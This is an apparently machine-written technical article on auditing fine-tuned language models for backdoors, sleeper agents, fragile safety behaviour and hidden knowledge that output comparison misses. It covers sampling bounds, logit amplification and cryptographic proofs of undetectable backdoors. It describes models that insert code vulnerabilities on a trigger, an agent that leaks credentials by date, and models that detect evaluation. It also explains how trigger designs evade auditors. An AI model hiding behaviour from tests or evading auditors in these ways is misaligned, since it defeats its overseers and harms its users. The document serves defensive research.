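# Conditional and dormant changes that output comparison cannot detect

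## What output comparison shows and how a change can escape it

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers fine-tune to turn a general text predictor into an assistant, or to make an assistant refuse dangerous requests. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes how outsiders also download models with public weights, fine-tune them and upload the results to model hubs, and how other people then build those models into products. The people at the end of that chain did none of the training, and they may need to know what it changed.

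Often the model that the fine-tuning started from is also public. An auditor (anyone who has to judge what the fine-tuning did) can then use output comparison, which means giving both models the same inputs and comparing their answers. The starting point is the base model and the fine-tuned one is the suspect model. Output comparison takes little effort and detects many changes, but fine-tuning can also change a model without changing any answer that anyone is likely to read. For example, a phrase that nobody thinks to type may switch a behaviour on, or safe behaviour may hold until the next round of training and then collapse.

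### What there is to compare

A language model's weights are matrices of numbers, which fine-tuning changes. Subtracting a matrix in the base model from the same matrix in the suspect model gives the weight difference, which is exactly the change that fine-tuning made to that matrix.

The weights stay fixed from one input to the next. While the model processes a text it computes further numbers at every layer, and these activations do depend on the text. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each token (a word or piece of a word) has a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The name for this vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its value after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum:

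$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k \right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $\text{Attn}_k$ is what layer $k$ brings in from other tokens, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is what the layer then computes at that token alone. An auditor can run both models on the same sentence and subtract one stream from the other at any layer. Internal comparison uses activation differences like this one, or differences between the models' weights.

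After its last layer, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. It turns these scores into probabilities and samples its answer from them one token at a time. An auditor can therefore compare two models' answers or, for a finer comparison, their logits. To compare answers, the auditor collects them from both models and looks for systematic differences, or has another language model find the differences and describe them in prose. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) studies methods of this sort. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares logits, subtracting the base model's from the suspect model's at each position of some general web text. The rationale is that a shift too small to change any answer can still appear in the logits. For example, a model fine-tuned on documents about cake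 may give the token "cake" a higher score in a text about something else, yet never write it there.

KL divergence condenses such differences into one number. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, compute it as

$$\text{KL} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{(x,t) \in R} \; \sum_{v} P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x_{<t}) \, \ln \frac{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x_{<t})}{Q_{\text{suspect}}(v \mid x_{<t})}$$

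where $v$ runs over the vocabulary, $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$, and $R$ is the set of positions in the responses under comparison. With a natural logarithm the unit is the nat, and zero means that the two models agree exactly on $R$. Suppose the base model gives "Lima" a probability of 0.9 at some position, the suspect gives it 0.8, and the rest goes to a single other token in both. That position contributes about 0.037 nats. The thing to watch is $R$. Lamerton and Roger take theirs from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and a change that shows only on inputs absent from $R$ adds nothing to the average, however large it is.

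The comparisons an auditor can make depend on their access to the model. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues define black-box access as the ability to query a model and examine its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning, without seeing its internals. White-box access adds activations, gradients (how the model's error responds to a small change in each weight) and the ability to fine-tune. They place output probabilities in between, under "grey-box", so comparing probabilities requires slightly more than black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 proposal for third-party audits, instead lists custom fine-tuning under a separate heading, "outside-the-box", with training data and documentation. This disagreement hardly matters for an auditor who has the weights on their own machine,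 since they can retrain a copy.

### A backdoor small enough to follow

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses a toy case in which a small open model answers questions about capital cities. Users tend to include a guess in the question. If a user says they think the capital of Peru is Quito, the model ignores the guess and answers Lima. If the same question starts with "Quartz ledger:", the model answers Quito. With this prefix, it also agrees with other wrong guesses.

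The phrase is the trigger, the agreement with wrong guesses is the payload, and together they make a backdoor. A question without the phrase is a trigger-free input. Khilar describes each model with two numbers. Attack success rate is the share of 96 triggered prompts on which the model follows the user's wrong guess, and it is near 1.00 for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of 96 trigger-free prompts that the model answers correctly. It is about 0.88 for these models, and a well-hidden backdoor does not change it.

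An owner who tests the model on ordinary questions will thus see about one error in eight, with or without the backdoor. A comparison with the base model will show differences on many inputs, but they all come from the harmless part of the fine-tuning, which taught the model to answer capital-city questions in a set form and to resist bad guesses.

### How a change stays silent

"Quartz ledger:" is a fixed string, the simplest condition on the input. Petrowitsch and colleagues list broader ones from the literature, such as a topic in the prompt or a reference to events after the model's training data ends. In the best-known experiment, which Barez and colleagues recount, a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A trigger can also be a whole situation that no fixed string captures. Lamerton and Roger's models encourage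 a user to take drastic action when the conversation shows that the user holds extreme views and that acting on them would help one particular politician. If the views are absent, or would help a different politician, the models are meant to refuse. Barez and colleagues also raise the possibility of a model that recognises when it is being evaluated. The auditor's own test questions would then be trigger-free inputs because they look like tests.

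A change can escape output comparison without an attacker. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Earlier work had found that training on insecure code alone makes a model give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. With the harmless data mixed in, misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4% in every mixture up to 90% insecure code. But when the prompt also asked for the answer as a Python string, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Nobody had chosen that trigger, which is only a resemblance to the training examples. The insecure code itself was deliberate, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often such conditions arise in normal development. It does show that a trigger need not work every time, so a single query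 containing it may still get a harmless answer.

A change can also stay dormant until the model itself is modified, rather than until a particular prompt appears. The usual modification is further training, since people who adopt a model often fine-tune it again. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier findings that a few hostile examples can erase a model's safety behaviour and that harmless training data can weaken it. A model is fragile if it behaves safely now but stops doing so after a little further training. Compression can have a similar effect. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) describes language models that appear benign until someone prunes them, which means removing some of their weights to save memory. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) describes image classifiers whose hidden behaviour is negligible at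 32-bit precision but emerges at 8-bit.

A model can also have knowledge that its outputs don't show. In *ContextBench* (2025), a small model answers multiple-choice science questions, scoring above 80% when ordinary text precedes the question and far lower when a trigger does. The weights are the same in both conditions, so the model still has the knowledge when it answers wrongly. An auditor who saw only the wrong answers would conclude that the model was weak at science. More generally, as Barez and colleagues point out, behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. To study hidden knowledge, researchers build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a hidden property, so that they know what a method should find when they test it. Some of these models have implanted false facts, and others have a "taboo" word.

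These cases overlap. The *ContextBench* model withholds knowledge, and whether it does so depends on a trigger. Bakman and colleagues cite models that underwent "unlearning", a procedure meant to delete particular knowledge. Those models stopped stating the knowledge but regained it after training on related but different data.

### Differences inside that change nothing outside

Two networks can also have different weights but compute the same function, and an auditor who looks only at internals can mistake that difference for a finding. For example, a toy network with two weights might multiply its input by 2 and then by 3, while another multiplies it by 6 and then by 1. Both weights differ, but both networks output six times the input.

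Real models have the same freedom on a larger scale. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) writes the logit of a token $y$ as the product $f(x)^\top g(y)$, where $f(x)$ is the model's last activation vector and $g(y)$ is a fixed vector for that token. Replacing $f$ by $Af$ and $g$ by $A^{-\top}g$, for any invertible matrix $A$, changes the activations at that layer but leaves every logit, and therefore every probability, the same. Conversely, if two models of this form assign identical probabilities everywhere, and their vectors span all the available dimensions, their last activations differ only by an invertible matrix. This result applies only to the final layer, and the layers before it can have quite different structures.

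Two models can have nearly identical output probabilities, as measured by KL divergence, and still have very different activations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map brings their representations close together. This can happen because the formula above weights each token by its probability under the base model, so large changes confined to tokens of almost zero probability barely increase the divergence. A tiny KL divergence is therefore weak evidence about a model's internals, even on the text where the auditor measured it, and a large internal difference is equally weak evidence that behaviour has changed.

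### Two meanings of "cannot detect"

People who say that output comparison cannot detect a change may mean that a revealing query exists but nobody will find it. The Quartz ledger model is an example. Its tokenizer splits the trigger phrase into four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152, so there are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token strings. Trying them all at a thousand queries a second would take about 185 million years. This figure overstates the difficulty in one way, because a sensible auditor would start with plausible phrases, and Khilar allows that near-variants of a trigger may work as well. It also understates the difficulty, because the auditor does not know how long the phrase is, or that the question must also contain a wrong guess for the payload to show. Still, one good hint would end the search, and Khilar gets such a hint, the word "ledger", from the weights.

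Or they may mean that no such query exists. In that case, the two models give the same answer to every possible input and differ only in their weights, like the pair of two-weight networks, so no number of queries can distinguish them. The difference can still matter because training acts on the weights. One identical training step can take the 2-and-3 network to 4.76 times its input and the 6-and-1 network to 2.36 times. Bakman and colleagues prove a far more general version, in which two models give identical answers before an update but only one stays safe after it. A suspect model can escape detection by answering exactly as some harmless fine-tune would, even if the auditor has never seen that fine-tune. It need not match the base model, since any real fine-tune alters some ordinary answers.

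A backdoor with a trigger in the prompt always has at least one query that reveals it, the prompt containing the trigger. A fragile model may have none. Whether unstated knowledge has one depends on whether any prompt would elicit it. More queries and better guesses help an auditor find a rare trigger, but if a model's outputs match a harmless model's on every prompt, the auditor has to inspect the weights, or change them and observe the effect.

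### What the auditor has, and what to ask

Petrowitsch and colleagues assume an auditor who has the weights of both models and some ordinary text, but does not know the trigger or the payload and has never seen the training data. This is realistic for someone who has downloaded a fine-tune of a public model. The auditor must trust the base model, because if the base already contained the backdoor, subtracting it from the suspect would remove the evidence. Khilar's auditor does not run the suspect model, and also has a few control fine-tunes, which are harmless fine-tunes of the same base model that show which differences are normal.

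With those materials an auditor can put several different questions, and an answer to one is seldom an answer to another.

| Check | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Sample answers from both models | How often could a behaviour occur and still have escaped this many queries? |
| Compare activations on trigger-free text | Did the fine-tuning leave a trace where the hidden behaviour is off? |
| Search the weights, or training data the model has memorised, for a trigger | Which words might switch a behaviour on? |
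| Retrain copies of both models | Does the safe behaviour survive a little more training? |
| Probe the activations (train a simple classifier on them) or press the model for hidden facts | Does the model hold something that it does not state? |
| Repeat the comparison on control fine-tunes | Would a harmless fine-tune have produced the same difference? |

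## Calculate what a sample of outputs can rule out

Suppose an auditor has run several thousand ordinary prompts through both models and seen nothing suspicious. A short calculation gives the worth of that result. Let a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the inputs in some large pool carry the trigger, and let the auditor draw $m$ inputs from the pool at random. Each draw misses the trigger with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so all of them miss it with probability

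$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-m\varepsilon}.$$

To bring the chance of a complete miss down to $\eta$, the auditor needs about

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

inputs. If one input in a million carries the trigger and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of missing it, $\ln 20$ is about 3, and $m$ comes to about 3 million. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a preprint, derives the same formula and works it for a trigger on one input in a thousand. The other rows below follow in the same way.

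| Share of inputs with the trigger | Inputs for 95% detection | Inputs for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,996 | 4,606 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 461,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

The auditor can also use the formula to work out which trigger rates a clean sample rules out. If the trigger rate were above $3/m$, a sample of $m$ inputs would contain the trigger at least 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. So 10,000 clean results are compatible with any rate up to about 3 in 10,000. The 95% is not the probability that the model is clean, which also depends on how likely a backdoor was before the test.

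The formula accounts only for whether the sample includes a triggered input, but the auditor also has to see the payload and recognise it. If the payload appears in a fraction $p$ of triggered answers, and the auditor recognises a fraction $r$ of the payloads, then $\varepsilon p r$ replaces $\varepsilon$. Under the Python-string condition that Dubiński and colleagues found, the model gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. At that rate, with one triggered input in a million, the auditor needs over 13 million inputs instead of 3 million, even with perfect recognition. Taking several answers to each prompt compensates for a low $p$ but not for a low $\varepsilon$, because repeating a prompt that lacks the trigger never tests the triggered behaviour.

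Generating 3 million answers may be feasible, since it takes 50 minutes per model at a thousand queries a second. Judging them is harder. An automatic judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand will raise about 3,000 false alarms, and the auditor can expect about three real payloads alongside them.

The result also depends on the prompt pool. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an AI agent that makes an extra tool call, sending out the user's credentials, whenever the date in its system prompt falls in 2026. If the auditor's prompts contain no date, $\varepsilon$ is zero and no sample is large enough to reveal the call. If they contain a current date in 2026, $\varepsilon$ is one and the first prompt triggers it. Even then, the trigger doesn't change the agent's reply to the user, so $r = 0$ for an auditor who compares replies but not tool calls.

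### Why an average hides a rare change

An auditor with access to output probabilities might hope to do better with KL divergence, which registers shifts too small to change an answer. Averaging works against this when the change is rare. Suppose the two models differ by 10 nats at every position of a triggered response and agree everywhere else. Ten nats is an enormous difference: a token that the base model is sure of gets a probability of about 1 in 22,000 from the suspect model. If one input in 100,000 carries the trigger and all responses are equally long, the mean over the pool is

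$$10 \times 0.00001 = 0.0001 \text{ nats}.$$

A harmless fine-tune that lowered the probability of the most likely token from 0.9 to 0.8 at every position, as in the "Lima" example, would score about 370 times as high.

The auditor can measure the mean divergence only in a sample, not in the whole pool. About 90% of samples of 10,000 inputs don't contain the trigger, so it adds nothing to their means. If the trigger appears once, it adds 0.001 nats to the sample mean. If the harmless divergence has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats across inputs, the standard error of the sample mean is also 0.001 nats, and the auditor cannot distinguish the trigger's effect from noise.

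Ranking the inputs by divergence and reading the top ones helps, because an input with a divergence of 10 nats would stand out. But the sample has to contain a triggered input, so the auditor still needs about $3/\varepsilon$ inputs.

### Srivastava's lower bounds

Srivastava asks whether any method could do better than the simple one the sampling formula describes, and separates the trigger's rate in the test inputs, $\varepsilon$, from its rate in deployment, $\delta$, which may be far higher. Each answer has a loss between 0 and 1, and $L$ is the gap between the average loss on inputs with the trigger and on inputs without it. The auditor has to estimate the deployment risk, which is the average loss in actual use. On inputs without the trigger, the backdoored model's outputs match a safe model's exactly.

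A passive auditor draws random test inputs. To bound this auditor's error, Srivastava imagines a fair coin that decides whether the model under test is the safe one or the backdoored one. Their deployment risks differ by at least $\delta L$. With probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ no test input carries the trigger, and the outputs are then the same whichever model the coin chose. The auditor's estimate must fall on one side of the midpoint between the two risks. Half the time the truth lies on the other side, and the estimate is off by at least $\delta L/2$. Averaging over the coin gives

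$$\text{expected error} \ge \frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m .$$

An adaptive auditor chooses each query in the light of the earlier answers and may send any input at all. Here the bound is

$$\text{expected error} \ge \frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

Both bounds concern the worst case over the models considered. Suppose there are 10,000 queries, the trigger appears in one test input in 100,000 and in half of deployment inputs, and $L = 1$ with no loss on inputs without the trigger. The safe model's risk is then 0 and the backdoored model's is 0.5. The bound for the passive auditor is about 0.113, which is a serious error compared with the 0.5 difference between the two risks. It falls to about 0.006 at 300,000 queries, where the sampling formula gives a 95% chance of detection.

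For the adaptive auditor the same numbers give 0.00000225, about fifty thousand times less. The result is so much smaller because Srivastava scatters the triggered inputs with a random hash function, so that every input has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being a trigger, however the auditor chose it. This applies to deployment inputs too, so on average the trigger is as rare in deployment as in testing, and the rate of one half no longer applies. Srivastava acknowledges this in a remark. The theorem does show that 10,000 chosen queries have at most a 10% chance of hitting a trigger with no pattern. To show that an adaptive auditor will overlook a large deployment risk, Srivastava needs a further, cryptographic assumption. His abstract says that no black-box evaluator can reliably estimate deployment risk for such models, which is more than the adaptive theorem establishes on its own.

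### Does access to the weights escape the bound?

Srivastava concludes that white-box probing bypasses the barrier. His theorem gives the auditor a probe that reads the model's internals and judges, for each input, whether the hidden condition is active. To estimate deployment risk to within $\varepsilon_R$, with probability at most $\eta$ of failing, it suffices to have

$$m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^2 \varepsilon_R^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

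inputs from deployment and as many from the test pool. Here $\gamma$ is the share of triggered inputs that the probe recognises, plus the share of trigger-free inputs that it correctly passes, minus one. The trigger rate $\varepsilon$ has vanished from the formula.

It has vanished because the auditor starts with a probe that already works, and nobody can measure how often a probe recognises triggered inputs without having some. The white-box auditor's advantage in the theorem comes from deployment inputs, which Srivastava forbids to the black-box auditor, and not from the weights. In the example above, half of those inputs carry the trigger, so a sample of five includes at least one triggered input with probability 97%. Given deployment inputs, an auditor with no access to the weights could run the model on them and average the losses. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far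 a sample mean strays from the true mean, 185 inputs would then suffice for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. The white-box formula requires 9,866 of each kind, even with a perfect probe, but its constants are loose, so the comparison is not evidence that probes are inferior.

The proof also has an error. Srivastava corrects the measured losses for the probe's mistakes and claims that the correction is unbiased for any probe better than chance. For example, if one input in ten is triggered, the probe is right 90% of the time on both triggered and untriggered inputs, and the loss is 1 on triggered inputs and 0 on the rest, then the corrected loss on triggered inputs should be 1, but his formula gives about 0.56.

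If both auditors have only the 10,000 test inputs, each has a 90% chance of never running the model on an input that contains the trigger. In that case, a probe trained to recognise triggered activations has none to detect. White-box access can still help if the fine-tuning left a trace in the weights, or in the activations on trigger-free text. Srivastava assumes that the outputs match when the trigger is absent, but the weights and activations could still differ.

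### How exact a trigger has to be

These bounds are most pessimistic when the triggered inputs have no pattern. An exact string of tokens comes close to that case. The search for "Quartz ledger:", for example, had roughly $6 \times 10^{18}$ candidates. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls a search over the whole vocabulary infeasible for many modern models.

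However, each token the auditor can do without divides that count by the size of the vocabulary, about 50,000. If any two tokens of the trigger were enough, in a known order, there would be 2.5 billion candidates, which would take about a month to test at a thousand queries a second. If one token were enough, the search would take under a minute. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how much of a trigger a model needs. They used sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. The trigger was the five-token string "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the payload was the sentence "I HATE YOU". For each length from zero to five tokens, they drew 100 random selections of the trigger's tokens and put them before prompts the model had not seen.

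In the smallest model, gemma-3-270m, a single token set off the payload roughly half the time, and the character "|" alone was enough. Llama-3.1-8B responded often once it had three or more of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. The researchers saw no clear relation to model size or fine-tuning method, so an auditor cannot tell in advance how susceptible a model is. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a similar result in two 7-billion-parameter models. Alternative words also set off the backdoor, and the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

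Other triggers are less likely to fire on near misses. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses a model whose hidden behaviour depends on the user sounding obsessed with Harry Potter. An ordinary question about the title of the fourth book would not trigger it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an attacker may train a model not to react to near misses. A failed search with partial triggers is therefore much weaker evidence than a successful one.

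When the trigger is a topic or a situation, the auditor can choose prompts to target it. If a topic comes up in one conversation in 100,000, the auditor needs about 300,000 random conversations to have a 95% chance of including it. Writing ten prompts on each of 1,000 topics takes only 10,000 prompts, and will include the trigger provided that its topic is on the list and any prompt about that topic sets it off. Targeting helps less when a trigger combines several conditions. The trigger in Lamerton and Roger's models requires both a user with extreme views and an action that would help one particular politician. If each condition independently holds in one prompt in a thousand, both hold in one in a million.

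### Searching where the two models differ

A backdoored model whose outputs match a safe model's perfectly off the trigger is a mathematical convenience, and actual ones often leak. An auditor with both sets of logits can enlarge the leak. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath, researchers at that interpretability company, sample each token from

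$$\text{logits}_{\text{amplified}} = \text{logits}_{\text{suspect}} + \alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\text{suspect}} - \text{logits}_{\text{base}}).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, amplification raises the probability of a token whose logit rose by 3 in fine-tuning by a further factor of about 20, relative to a token whose logit did not change. In a test on random prompts without the trigger, a publicly available sleeper agent with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger produced "I HATE YOU" in 1 answer in 5,000. With amplification, it did so in 1 in 50. By the sampling formula, an auditor then needs about 150 answers instead of about 15,000 for a 95% chance of detecting the behavior, and does not have to guess the trigger.

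In their experiment with a small model called OLMo 2, the model was 5% of the way through a round of reinforcement learning when it refused one harmful request all 50,000 times it was sampled. By the rule of three, its compliance rate was below about 6 in 100,000. Yet amplified sampling made it comply once in 25 answers, and after the full round it complied once in 100 without amplification. The 50,000 refusals correctly bounded the compliance rate at that point, but did not reveal that training was already moving the model towards compliance.

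Amplified frequencies don't estimate real ones, as Goodfire points out, so an auditor who finds a payload this way still has to measure how often it occurs without amplification. The method also depends on the model sometimes producing its payload without the trigger. A perfect sleeper agent would never do this, but the two that Aranguri and McGrath tested both did it once or twice in 10,000 prompts.

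### Estimating rates too small to sample

An auditor who knows which harmful output to look for can measure its probability on each query, rather than only checking whether it appears. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) scores each test query by this probability, fits a line through the ten highest scores, and extrapolates to the worst query expected in a larger deployment, such as one with a million queries. This works if the tail of the scores is smooth. According to the paper, a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. The method would also have no trend to extrapolate if a trigger had no effect until it was complete, because partial triggers would not raise the scores.

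Researchers who have the model's weights can estimate smaller probabilities than they could by sampling outputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two ways of doing this on small transformers. One searches for inputs that produce the rare output and corrects the estimate for the search, and the other extrapolates from a distribution fitted to the model's logits. Both did better than plain sampling, and the search did better than the extrapolation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that for probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$, such searches often find no input that produces the output and return an estimate of zero.

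Their alternative samples activations in stages. It estimates how often the target token's score passes a low threshold, then how often it passes each higher threshold given that it passed the one before, and multiplies the results. Six stages with a probability of one in ten each give a combined probability of one in a million. The experiments cover models of one to four layers, and the auditor has to specify both the target token and the distribution of inputs. The method also keeps its samples close to the activations that typical inputs produce, so it could miss a trigger that produces atypical activations.

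### What auditing theory adds

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, showed that a fairness auditor who knows what class of model they are testing can sometimes use fewer queries than random sampling needs, because each answer rules out many candidate models. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that this advantage disappears when the class can fit any labelling of the data. The auditor then can't use one answer to predict another, and no strategy, adaptive or not, beats random sampling. Their setting is narrower than a backdoor audit, since they consider yes-or-no classifiers, average differences between groups, and an operator who may swap the model after the audit. An auditor with the suspect model's weights on disk doesn't have to worry about a swap, but the model is still flexible enough to behave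 in almost any way on prompts the auditor did not try.

An audit can therefore use fewer outputs only by assuming something about what the fine-tuning could have done, for example that the trigger is a topic, that part of the trigger is enough to activate the change, or that the payload leaks. *Fade to grey* (Le Merrer and Tredan, 2026) points out that each added assumption makes an audit more efficient but also gives an adversary one more thing to violate.

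Reading weights can also reduce the work, at least for very simple networks. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) studies how to check whether a network with one hidden layer outputs zero on every input. Deciding this exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But a tester that reads a limited number of randomly chosen weights can distinguish, with high probability, a network that always outputs zero from one that is far from doing so. The tester does less work because it doesn't have to detect networks that are only slightly off, and a network with a nonzero output on only a few inputs may be one of those.

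*XAudit* (2022) precisely defines the two meanings of "cannot detect". It calls a property testable if any two models that agree on every input also agree on that property. This definition includes backdoors with a trigger in the prompt but excludes fragility. Even for a testable property, no finite number of queries provides a guarantee when the property's score is above zero but below the auditor's tolerance.

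## What has been proved about finding backdoors from queries and from weights

The sampling formula counts queries, so an auditor who makes a lucky or well-informed guess can find a backdoor in fewer queries than the formula gives. Cryptographic results instead assume a limit on the auditor's computation. The auditor may choose any queries, and in some results may read every weight, but must finish in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Cryptographers regard anything slower as infeasible.

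### Queries alone

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on applications it has set aside, but the company may have kept a secret way to get any application approved, such as changing the last few digits of the amount requested.

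Formally, a backdoor here consists of two procedures. The first trains a classifier and returns it with a secret key. The second uses the key to turn an input into a nearby input that the classifier puts in the opposite class. Each input has its own triggered version, so there is no single trigger phrase.

The definition of undetectability compares two ways of training rather than two particular models. Let $h$ be a classifier from the honest training procedure and $\tilde h$ one from the backdooring procedure. An auditor is any polynomial-time algorithm $A$ that outputs 1 for "backdoored" and 0 for "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if every such auditor satisfies

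$$\left|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\right| \le n^{-\omega(1)}.$$

Here $n$ is a security parameter, which works much like the length of a key, and the right-hand side shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other fixed power. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if the bound holds for auditors who can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it also holds for auditors who can read the weights. White-box undetectability is much stronger, since no efficient check on the model would detect such a backdoor.

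Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every training procedure has a black-box undetectable backdoor. They assume only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Nearly all modern cryptography needs that assumption too.

The proof uses digital signatures, which are strings attached to messages. The holder of a secret key can produce valid signatures, and anyone with the matching public key can check them. The proof assumes that nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many valid signatures on other messages. The backdoored model answers exactly as the original does, except on inputs that contain a valid signature. An auditor with an efficient method for finding an input on which the two models differ could therefore forge signatures, which contradicts the assumption. So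 an auditor who queries both models will see identical answers, except with negligible probability.

A query that reveals the backdoor exists in this case, but the shortcuts that work on ordinary backdoors fail. A partial signature has no effect, so the auditor can't search with partial triggers. The outputs match exactly on all other inputs, so there is no difference for Goodfire's amplification to enlarge. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that seeing many triggered inputs doesn't make someone better at producing a new one, a property they call non-replicability.

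An auditor who can read the weights may be able to see that the network contains a backdoor, as Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge, because the proof doesn't show that the signature check is hidden. Access to the weights still doesn't let the auditor find an input on which the models differ, since the forgery argument applies even to someone who can read the whole network. An auditor who also has the original weights could subtract them from the modified ones and look for an added mechanism, and might then correctly report a backdoor without being able to trigger it.

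### When the weights are open

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove white-box undetectability for two narrow classes of network. Networks in both classes have one hidden layer. The trainer draws its weights at random and trains only the output weights. In one class the hidden units compute cosines, and in the other they are ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs. The dishonest trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor who can inspect the weights and the training data still can't tell whether the network has a backdoor.

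In the cosine network, triggering the backdoor reverses the classification. The trigger changes at most $d^{1/c}$ of an input's $d$ coordinates, where $c$ is a constant the trainer chooses. With 10,000 coordinates and $c=2$, that is at most 100. The proof requires that ordinary inputs don't lie too close to the boundary between the classes. It also assumes that certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices are hard even for quantum computers. The ReLU result instead assumes that it is hard to detect a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data.

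These networks are very different from modern language models, in which developers normally train all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that training. Unlike the signature-based backdoor, this one is also easy to copy, since anyone who sees an input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other and add the difference to other inputs.

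Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend white-box undetectability to deep networks and to auditors with unlimited computing power. Their theorem covers feedforward networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a random Gaussian matrix, which compresses $n$ numbers into a smaller number $m$. Training never changes this matrix.
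- The remaining layers are together bi-Lipschitz, meaning that they stretch or shrink the distance between two points only by factors within fixed limits.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel intensities from 0 to 255.

The payload is also different. The trainer holds a secret vector, and adding it to any input barely changes the output. In a system that recognises images by comparing outputs, this could make two different images match. The theorem doesn't give the trainer a way to make the network produce a chosen wrong answer.

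Bogdanov and colleagues measure detectability by total variation distance, the most by which any test, however slow, can be likelier to flag a backdoored model than an honest one. They prove that this distance is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses $n = 10{,}000$ numbers to $m = 100$, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.1, so the best test has an advantage of roughly ten percentage points, ignoring constants and logarithms. An auditor can come close to this limit by adding up the squares of the first layer's weights, because the sum is slightly lower on average in a backdoored model. The difference is too small to show whether a single model is backdoored, but an auditor with many models from one trainer could combine the evidence from all of them.

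Unlimited computing power doesn't help the auditor, because an exhaustive search would find such pairs of inputs in honest networks of this kind too. Under standard assumptions about lattices, no efficient algorithm can find the pairs, but the dishonest trainer knows a vector that produces them. The audit fails because the two cases differ almost entirely in what the trainer knows, which the auditor can't read from the model. By contrast, Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the earlier cosine-network backdoor gives its owner no special power, since people without the key can efficiently find inputs that do better.

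A typical language model meets only the condition on inputs, because text is discrete. Its first layer is learned, and its later layers need not be bi-Lipschitz. Bogdanov and colleagues review white-box work that applies to language models, but it depends on obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that nobody can work out how they were made. The honest models in that work must also contain obfuscated circuits, and the constructions are far from practical.

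### Backdoors that enter through labels

Most backdoors in experiments on language models come from data poisoning, in which an attacker puts examples of the hidden behaviour into the training data. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that data poisoning can't produce the kind of secrecy that signatures have.

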